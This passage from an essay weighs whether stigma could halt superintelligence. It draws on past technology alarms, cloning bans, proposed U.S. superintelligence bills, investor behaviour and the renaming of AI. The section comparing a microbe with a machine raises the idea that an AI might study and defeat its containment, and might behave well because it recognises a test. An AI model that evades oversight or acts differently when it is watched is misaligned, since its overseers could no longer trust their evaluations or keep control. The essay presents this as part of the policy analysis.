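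The epidemic did not come after the NIH relaxed its rules either, so the good outcome owed more to biology than to Asilomar. By contrast, two chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. Anyone who looked only at how many people later died might call that warning a false alarm. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) writes that a strong enough argument for a danger will probably change what people do, and so prevent the disaster that would have proved it right.

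No list of past alarms can include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write the list. If the inhabitants of each of 1,000 planets developed ten technologies, each with a 10 percent chance of wiping them out, about 349 planets would still have survivors. Historians on those planets would report that all ten alarms were false, and so would historians on planets where the technologies were harmless. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who rely on such records will underestimate the risk of extinction.

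The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that survival is evidence of safety. In the example, survival is nearly three times as likely on a harmless planet as on a dangerous one. But someone who began with even odds on which kind of planet they lived on would still, after surviving, put the chance that it was dangerous at 26 percent (0.349 ÷ 1.349). Even if Thomas is right, a short record of survival can't rule out a serious risk.

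### Which technologies to count

How reassuring the past is depends on which warnings about technology someone chooses to count. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of an event from a few earlier trials by adding one to the number of times it happened and dividing by the number of trials plus two. The table applies this rule to four possible lists of warnings.

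| Warnings on the list | Total | Came true | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics from recombinant bacteria, illness from GM food, unsafe meat from cloned animals | 3 | 0 | 1/5 = 20% |
| The same, plus brain tumours from mobile phones, harm from microwave ovens, and black holes from particle colliders | 6 | 0 | 1/8 = 13% |
| The same six, plus harm from leaded petrol, asbestos, ozone-destroying gases and overused antibiotics | 10 | 4 | 5/12 = 42% |
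| Only warnings that humanity might end: the first atomic test and particle colliders | 2 | 0 | 1/4 = 25% |

None of these figures estimates the risk from AI. Laplace's rule starts at even odds before any cases are counted, which is far too high for most disasters, and the four warnings that came true were about serious harm, not extinction. The result also depends heavily on which cases are included. Adding four raises it from 13 to 42 percent, and nobody has a neutral way to decide whether asbestos belongs on the list. Some fears can't be counted either way because they remain untested. In 2000 Joy thought it quite likely that within twenty years someone would make the breakthrough needed for tiny machines able to build almost anything, including copies of themselves, but nobody has built one.

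Nielsen gives another reason not to rely too heavily on the past. Nobody today knows of what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way for a small group to do catastrophic damage, but someone may still find one. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. But Nielsen also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that humanity had faced similar tests before and "seems to have a congenital ability to come through". Nielsen agrees that people have coped surprisingly well, but he fears that superintelligence could create new dangers faster than they can respond.

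### The argument from cloning

Human cloning seems to support the opposite conclusion. Most people found it abhorrent, many governments banned it, and as far as anyone knows nobody has done it. A strong enough stigma might therefore stop superintelligence too. Carlsmith mentions cloning as an example of restraint, and the British peer Hunt says that countries have reached agreements on contentious subjects before, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

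*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues against stopping AI but accepts that some bans last. It contrasts moratoriums that ended quickly, such as those on recombinant DNA and on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, with others that became law, such as those on human cloning, gene-edited children and nuclear tests above ground. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The 1963 treaty held among its main signatories partly because it let them keep their weapons and continue testing them underground, which spread less fallout.

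Superintelligence differs from cloning in most of the ways that affect whether people give a technology up.

| | Human cloning | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A few would-be parents, most of whom have other ways to have a child | Nearly everyone who pays for intellectual work |
| Profit | Small | Possibly larger than from any earlier product |
| Military value | Almost none, since a clone takes as long to grow up as anyone else | Very large, if its owner could control it |
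| Ease of detection | A genetic test can identify a cloned child, though a clinic can hide the work | Large data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to tell what their owners are training |
| Capable actors | Many fertility clinics and laboratories could try | A handful of companies at present |

The number of capable actors is the only factor in the comparison that clearly favours a ban on superintelligence. Clark notes that just a few laboratories could do the disputed experiments in 1975, which probably made the pause easier to keep. But the number of companies able to build a given AI system grows as computing becomes cheaper. Hunt concedes that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage from superintelligence, but replies that they could lose control of their own weapons. That risk gives them a good reason for restraint only if they believe it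 exists.

The low demand for human clones also makes it hard to know how much effect the stigma had. Breeders and pet owners buy cloned animals. In 2013, scientists in Oregon cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells, which they hoped would have medical uses. The main use of cloning that people have avoided is creating a child, which few wanted to do and which would have been dangerous for the child.

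A ban on superintelligence would also be much harder to define than a ban on cloning, since an embryo is either a clone or it isn't. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that legislators in Britain and the United States had proposed bans on superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the British bill defines it as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the authorities. A developer might discover only after building a system that it met this definition, so the bill would also have officials monitor "precursors", the resources used to build superintelligence. Miotti, whose organisation drafted the bill, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that he wants to leave other AI development alone. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’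 ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the American bill's own sponsors describe AI already in use as having the traits they want to ban.

There are better precedents than cloning. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could expect substantial value from a technology but held back because it might harm others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, gives rough estimates of the value at stake in the three cases the group has investigated. Countries that rejected nuclear power gave up $1 billion to $10 billion and the chance to save 1,000 to 10,000 lives each year. By avoiding trials that deliberately infect volunteers, drug companies and ethics boards gave up at least $1 trillion and the chance to save 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic. The third case is geoengineering, the deliberate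 cooling of the climate, which AI Impacts values at over $1 trillion a year by the middle of the century. The group lists the genetic engineering of humans only as a plausible case it has not investigated.

Unlike the cloning ban, these cases show that opposition can outweigh enormous benefits. But AI Impacts looked for examples of restraint, so we can't use its list to estimate how often restraint fails. Much of the restraint was also local. Germany closed its nuclear power stations while France kept its own running, and each country got roughly the policy it wanted. But a country that gave up superintelligence would gain little safety if another went ahead. The prospects for restraint are better than in these cases in one respect. A superintelligence that escaped control would also endanger its builders, so they have a selfish reason to stop if they think the danger is real.

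### A microbe and a machine

A bacterium that escapes from a laboratory does so without planning, and its survival depends on where it happens to land. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* describes superintelligent systems as agents that could pursue their own objectives, whereas even nuclear weapons remain tools. If that is right, a barrier that stops every accidental escape might still fail against a system that studied it. This difference supports people who fear AI. However, a machine, unlike a microbe, can follow an instruction to stop, although that helps only while the machine obeys.

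Biologists could also weaken their organisms and still use them, since a strain that dies outside the laboratory can still copy a gene. AI companies sell the ability to plan and solve problems, which would also make an escaped system dangerous, so severely weakening that ability would ruin the product. This difference again supports the fear that AI will escape control, although companies can restrict what a system has access to without making it less intelligent.

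AI and biotechnology differ less in the cost of copying than people often suppose. Copying a program costs almost nothing, but so does copying a bacterium, which needs only sugar and a few salts. Software can cross the world in seconds, and a stolen AI model would be as hard to recall as a germ. However, today's most capable AI systems need expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, which somebody can cut off. That is reassuring for now, but the fear of losing control will be better founded if powerful systems become able to run on ordinary computers.

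The people building AI warn of disaster themselves, including company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But the biologists' warning in 1974 was also sincere, and it was wrong about accidents, so expert alarm proves little by itself. How expert opinion changed afterwards is more informative. The biologists' alarm faded within about five years, whereas AI researchers have grown more worried, from the doubts of the 2009 panel to a median estimate of 10 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment. This supports the fear only moderately, because the biologists changed their minds after testing the danger, while AI researchers have mostly responded to faster progress.

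Biologists could test their containment in advance. In 1975, researchers had volunteers swallow the laboratory strain of *E. coli* and found that it soon disappeared from the gut, although Grace notes that the specially weakened strains later proved tougher than expected. Joy recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists feared the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and that a calculation put the danger at three in a million. AI developers have no such calculation, and a capable system might behave well because it recognises the test, whereas the bacteria behaved in the experiment as they would anywhere else. This difficulty of testing is the strongest support for the fear in this comparison. Developers have one advantage over biologists, since they can run exactly the same system thousands of times and examine its inner workings.

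### Repugnance at machine successors

Kass's argument that revulsion at cloning expresses a kind of wisdom might also apply to machines that replace humanity. Joy came close to making this argument when he wrote that his grandmother, a nurse, would have thought it "greatly arrogant" to design a robotic replacement species while people still struggle to manage themselves. He thought that common sense that respects the order of life is often right before the scientific evidence arrives.

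His own example shows the limits of that claim. The woman in it was right to warn against the overuse of antibiotics, but she had worked as a nurse since before the First World War, and her common sense came from long experience with patients. Nobody has experience with machine successors, so intuitions about them have had no chance to improve.

People may also be revolted by the wrong machines. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people find robots eerie when they look almost human. A data centre looks like a warehouse and a chatbot looks like a page of text, so neither is likely to seem eerie in this way. The replacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe would come through convenient software that people like and choose to use. If people relied on disgust to judge which machines were dangerous, they might ban a harmless android and still hand over their government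 to a program that didn't disgust them.

Wise revulsion is also harder to tell from prejudice with AI than with biotechnology. If the machines were conscious and kind, disgust at them might resemble the disgust people once felt at interracial marriage, but if they felt nothing, it would be a response to a real loss. People would feel equally disgusted in both cases, so they couldn't use their disgust to tell which kind of machine they were dealing with.

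The modest version of Kass's view, which treats widespread revulsion only as a reason to pause, also applies to superintelligence, and pausing makes more sense when a step can't be reversed. But most of this case for pausing rests on irreversibility, which is just as strong a reason for someone who feels no disgust.

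## What the stigma does to research, money, law and language

In May 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that a moral backlash could hold back advanced AI more effectively than strict regulation or a formal moratorium. He was writing for an essay contest on how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2043. He thought forecasters focused too much on the difficulty of the engineering and took the supply of people and money for granted.

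Miller described four effects the stigma would have. Researchers would leave the field once friends, partners and landlords came to see them as evil, since most could earn a good living in other kinds of computing. Investors would sell their shares, and because moral disgust spreads by contact, a large company that owned a stigmatized laboratory would have to close it or see its own share price fall. Suppliers, from chip makers to law firms and caterers, would refuse the business. Laws would become easier to pass and enforce, because people are willing to report those whose actions they consider evil.

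He cited chemical weapons and human cloning, which governments banned after the public came to abhor them, and cannabis, which many American states legalised after its stigma faded. These cases fit his argument but don't prove it, because the same facts about harm may have shaped both public feeling and the law. He also allowed twenty years for the backlash, so events up to late 2026 can't refute him.

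### Researchers

Some researchers have left AI companies, including Hinton in 2023 and Coxon in September 2026. Both feared the technology itself, and neither said that neighbours or friends had shunned him. Companies have competed fiercely for staff, and in the summer of 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each.

High pay doesn't rule out stigma, because employers may have to pay extra for work that others look down on. Jiří Novák and Pawel Bilinski found in *Social Stigma and Executive Compensation* (2018) that the heads of tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies earned more than comparable executives elsewhere. But Meta's offers have a simpler explanation. Very few people have the skills, and the company expected to make a great deal of money by hiring them.

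Miller expected stigma to drive researchers out of AI laboratories, but some employees of AI companies have stayed in their jobs while calling for a ban. Several publicly endorsed a bill to prohibit superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course.

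If people like them left, AI might become more dangerous. Suppose 30 of a laboratory's 100 researchers worry about losing control of AI, and stigma drives out half of them but only a tenth of the other 70. The laboratory loses 22 people, and the worried share of those who remain falls from 30 to 19 percent. Work slows somewhat, but the laboratory has also lost half of the people most likely to object to a reckless experiment.

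### Investors and suppliers

Investors have shown little sign of disgust. They valued OpenAI at about $29 billion in early 2023 and at $500 billion in October 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want to ban superintelligence, complained in a press release that companies were still putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*).

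Even a widespread boycott by investors might achieve little. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in *The Price of Sin* (2009) that pension funds and similar institutions held fewer shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies than in comparable businesses, and that these shares earned higher returns. A share that costs $100 and pays $5 a year returns 5 percent. If a boycott pushes the price down to $80, the next buyer earns 6.25 percent. Miller expected such buyers to lose heavily if the stigma lasted, but someone who keeps the share and collects the $5 a year earns that return even if the stigma never fades. Miller's argument is stronger for AI companies that still depend on new money to cover their losses, because a lower share price would force them to sell more of the company to raise the same amount.

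Suppliers have also formed closer ties with AI companies. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, announced plans in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. A large company can also supply its own chips. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that Amazon's new model, Ergo, appeared on 1 December 2026 alongside a chip for running AI.

The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested products on animals, shows how a boycott by suppliers can work. From 1999 activists pressured its bank, its insurer and its auditor, and all three eventually dropped it. The British government then arranged an account for the company at the Bank of England and insured it directly, and the company survived. So Miller's third route can work against a small firm, but a government that wants the research can keep the firm going. A government that saw AI as vital to its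 security would have much more reason to step in.

The closest thing to such a boycott in AI is local resistance to data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models. Voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). A Gallup poll found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building one in their area.

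Many of these voters probably had concerns other than superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times reports that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. People also blame data centres for higher electricity prices, which were not among the triggers Miller expected. He wrote mainly about lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violence. People may therefore slow AI down without stigmatizing it, because they don't want a noisy industrial building near their homes.

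Some politicians connect data centres with the larger fear of AI. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate bill *S. 4214* (2026), which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented this as a pause for the safety of humanity. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee.

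### Using what one fears

AI has become more popular as a tool while people have grown more worried about it. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 100 million in November 2023 to about 800 million in October 2025. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025.

If stigma means that people avoid something even when doing so hurts them, there is little stigma around today's AI. Many people who fear AI keep using it, unlike the shoppers who stopped buying apples because they feared Alar.

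This is weaker evidence about superintelligence. A translator who gives up chatbots loses hours of work every week, but AI companies have hundreds of millions of other customers, so her refusal would do almost nothing to stop superintelligence. She can fear it, keep using the chatbot and vote for a universal ban without contradicting herself. People who want higher fuel taxes drive cars for the same reason. Some people may also use AI because their employers require it.

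A town that votes against a data centre gives up tax revenue, so these votes seem to be better evidence of costly avoidance, although the net cost may be small or zero. Suppose a data centre would pay $12 million a year to a town of 40,000 households, or $300 each, and would also raise every household's electricity bill by $25 a month. The two amounts cancel out, so refusing it costs residents nothing. Their vote would suggest that they saw the building as tainted only if they turned down a clear gain, after counting noise and water use as well. The election results don't show whether they did.

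### From fear to prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The first signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

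The statement's two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific agreement on safety and public support, correspond to different fears. Scientific agreement would reassure people who expect machines to escape control. It would not reassure people who object to machines taking humanity's place, but they could still withhold their support. Because the ban can be lifted, someone can sign the statement without regarding superintelligence as permanently tainted. However, scientists may find it hard to agree on the safety of a system that nobody has built, so the ban could last indefinitely.

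Sanders went further in September 2026, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he sponsored with Casar, includes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence.

Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, the date of their second press release. MeriTalk (2026) gives the date as 3 September, but that day's press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, only announced "forthcoming legislation". The bill still had no number on the afternoon of 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It later became S. 5493.

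The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

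People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal order to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The prison sentences would apply to deliberate violations and some reckless ones, and the government could seize assets connected with a violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

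Some people who share the sponsors' concern did not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Others in the technology industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an agreement with other countries.

The bill was still in committee in early November. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December and plans to reintroduce the bill in the Congress that starts in January 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He has to do so because bills that haven't passed expire at the end of a Congress.

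Republicans have proposed action too. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley sponsored a bill for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI, including systems that might develop into superintelligence. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* records that it went to committee and hadn't reached a Senate floor debate. So far the fear has made laws easier to propose, but Congress has not passed any of these three bills, and Miller's fourth route requires enforceable laws.

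### Which systems a ban would cover

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their early one-page summary, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, the definition required a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also covered any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its general intelligence.

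This change could decide whether a real product was legal. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the same day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested it might qualify as AGI, Axios reported. If he was right, Astra matched human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the early definition would probably have covered it. The later definition would cover it only if it also exceeded people in most domains.

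The answer also depends on which humans the law refers to. Suppose testers compare a system with people in 100 kinds of intellectual work.

| Compared with | Kinds of work in which the system is better | Better in "a broad range"? | Better in "most"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| An average professional in that work | 45 | Probably | No |
| The best living expert | 10 | Doubtful | No |

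Whether a system counts as a banned superintelligence or an ordinary product can depend on the definition used. The Statement on Superintelligence mostly avoids this problem by describing systems that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. But a ban with such a strict definition might take effect too late, because a company could legally build a system just below the threshold.

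To address this danger, the bill also bans "precursor characteristics", which Reason says it defines as traits that could lead to superintelligence. A system with any one of the six listed traits would be illegal. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and hacking into computers by getting around restrictions.

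Reason magazine infers from the sponsors' description of today's AI that the bill would ban the most advanced models in use. Tom's Guide replies that it would not automatically ban every existing chatbot. Both could be correct, since a chatbot that only answers questions about train times has none of the six traits, while Astra might have several. Casar later suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against AI that improves itself without limits.

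The precursor rule resembles the way stigma spreads from a hazard to anything associated with it. The rule may still be rational, since governments also restrict chemicals that are harmless in storage but can be used to make explosives. Such restrictions work best when they name particular substances, whereas "could lead to" is so broad that a court might have to decide which branches of computer science it covers.

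### New names

Companies have tried to make superintelligence sound safer by adding an adjective. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence", which would help people pursue their own goals, and contrasted it with plans to automate all valuable work. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman announced Microsoft would pursue "humanist superintelligence", which would always serve people, stay within limits and work on specific problems such as medical diagnosis.

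Both labels address real fears, Zuckerberg's that machines will take people's place and Suleyman's that people will lose control. But neither adjective shows that engineers can build such a system, and a program that excels only at medicine would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense. Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, still issued his warning a year after the company began using its label.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, reports, websites and other official documents, as far as the law allows. The order, which Hindustan Times printed in full, does not change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

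The order justifies the change by arguing that today's systems do far more than imitate human intelligence and have outgrown a name from the 1950s. Trump had given a simpler reason at the United Nations a week earlier, saying that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Neither explanation mentions public fear, but Hindustan Times describes the new name as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation after a backlash over jobs and electricity prices.

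Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order changes only the name. "Super Intelligence" means whatever American law already defines as artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations towards goals set by humans, such as a program that suggests films. The only public consultation was a vote on Trump's social media account, which offered "super" and "superior" but not the option of keeping the old name. "Super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

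Critics also objected that the word was already in use. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* observes that "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning in AI and that Trump seemed unaware of it. When Trump promised at the United Nations to encourage superintelligence, Casar replied that experts were warning it could kill countless people. Schwartz (2026), in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, groups the order with Trump's earlier renaming of the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario.

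Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition reflecting the greater abilities described in the order. It is unclear whether he met the deadline, because the order requires him to send his proposal to the President but not to publish it. The old definition applies until the President or Congress replaces it.

Nobody seems to have tested whether "super intelligence" makes people feel better about AI, but researchers have tested other names. In two experiments with about 1,000 people for *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Markus Langer and colleagues described the same decision-making systems under different names. The name affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. But a name doesn't always matter, as Carpenter and Young found with "killer robots".

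A name can also affect some people more than others. For *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011), Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues asked Americans whether the planet was warming. Among Republicans, 44 percent thought "global warming" was real and 60 percent thought "climate change" was. Among Democrats, the figure was about 87 percent with either name. This suggests names matter most to people whose opinion is unsettled, though climate is a much more familiar subject than superintelligence.

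Renaming has worked better in some cases than in others. Hospitals dropped the misleading word "nuclear" from nuclear magnetic resonance imaging, which had never used radioactive material, and patients now accept MRI scans without thinking of bombs or reactors. The British nuclear site at Windscale, known for a serious fire in 1957, became Sellafield in 1981, but the cause of the concern remained and the new name soon acquired a bad reputation too. Pinker calls this second pattern the "euphemism treadmill", in which each new word picks up the associations of the thing it describes.

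The term "super intelligence" could make matters worse for its promoters because it gives everyday software the name of the system people most fear. It could also weaken the stigma around real superintelligence. If officials use the term for spam filters and map software, a proposal to ban superintelligence will sound absurd to anyone who knows only the official meaning.

### Whether stigma is a fair tool

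The argument for deliberately stigmatizing a technology is that stigma can have an effect before the law does. The United States never joined the 2008 treaty banning cluster bombs, which scatter small explosives over a wide area and can kill civilians years later. Yet in 2016 Textron, the last American company making them, announced it would stop, citing falling orders and the political climate. Activists and investors had spent years stigmatizing the weapons.

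Stigma could do something similar for AI companies that would like to slow down but fear falling behind. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared standards so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage, according to Phillips. A company that stood to gain $10 billion by going ahead while its rivals waited would still go ahead if public disapproval cost it $4 billion in lost staff and customers, but at a cost of $12 billion it would wait, even without a law.

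That calculation fails if a rival operates where nobody disapproves. Stigma can also weaken when a country feels threatened. In 2023 the United States sent cluster bombs from its stockpiles to Ukraine, and in 2025 Lithuania left the treaty banning them because it feared Russia. Superintelligence would tempt governments far more, since they might expect it to decide a war.

Stigma is also less precise than law because a crowd, unlike a court, doesn't hear the accused or fit the punishment to the offence. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill warned that society's disapproval can be harder to escape than state penalties because it reaches much further into people's lives. In the stigma Miller imagined, landlords won't rent to AI researchers, schools turn away their children, and cleaners and caterers refuse to work for their employers. Most of the people affected would have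 no say in whether a company built a superintelligence, and a researcher who looked for dangerous faults might suffer as much as the executive who ignored her reports.

The stigma can also affect harmless uses of AI. Mesut Cicek and colleagues reported in 2024 that people were less willing to buy products when the description mentioned artificial intelligence, especially if a fault would be risky or expensive. Jessica Reif and colleagues found in *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025) that people judged employees who used AI to be lazier and less competent than those who used other help. Both results show that a bad impression of AI already affects useful products and ordinary workers, though neither shows that fear of superintelligence was the cause. A campaign that didn't distinguish between kinds of AI would probably make that impression worse. For example, a patient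 who had learned to see all AI as evil might refuse a program that finds tumours.

A few people have gone from disapproval to threats or violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from a man who had belonged to the protest group Stop AI. The group had already expelled him and said it remained committed to non-violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. That month someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. The shooter left a note opposing data centres.

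These cases are rare, and the movement's leading organisations condemn violence, so the cases are weak evidence about the many people who want a ban. Still, someone who believes a company may kill everyone could persuade himself that violence is self-defence. That reasoning is poor even if he is right about the danger, because an attack on one executive would leave his company and its rivals in business and would discredit everyone who wanted to stop them peacefully. The activists who harassed Huntingdon Life Sciences and its suppliers failed to close it, and in 2009 a British court sent seven of them to prison for blackmail.

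Miller rejected violence and wanted just enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades. But nobody can control stigma that precisely, because each person who passes on a condemnation can make it harsher.

Campaigners have more control over what they condemn. In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that shame tends to reduce crime when a community condemns the act and takes the offender back, but to increase it when the community casts the offender out. His theory is about crime, and the evidence for it is mixed, but it suggests a fairer way to use disapproval against AI companies. Critics could condemn a decision to train a system without adequate safeguards, name the executives responsible, and say what would end the criticism. Employees such as Uribe and Scholz could then support a ban without first leaving their jobs.
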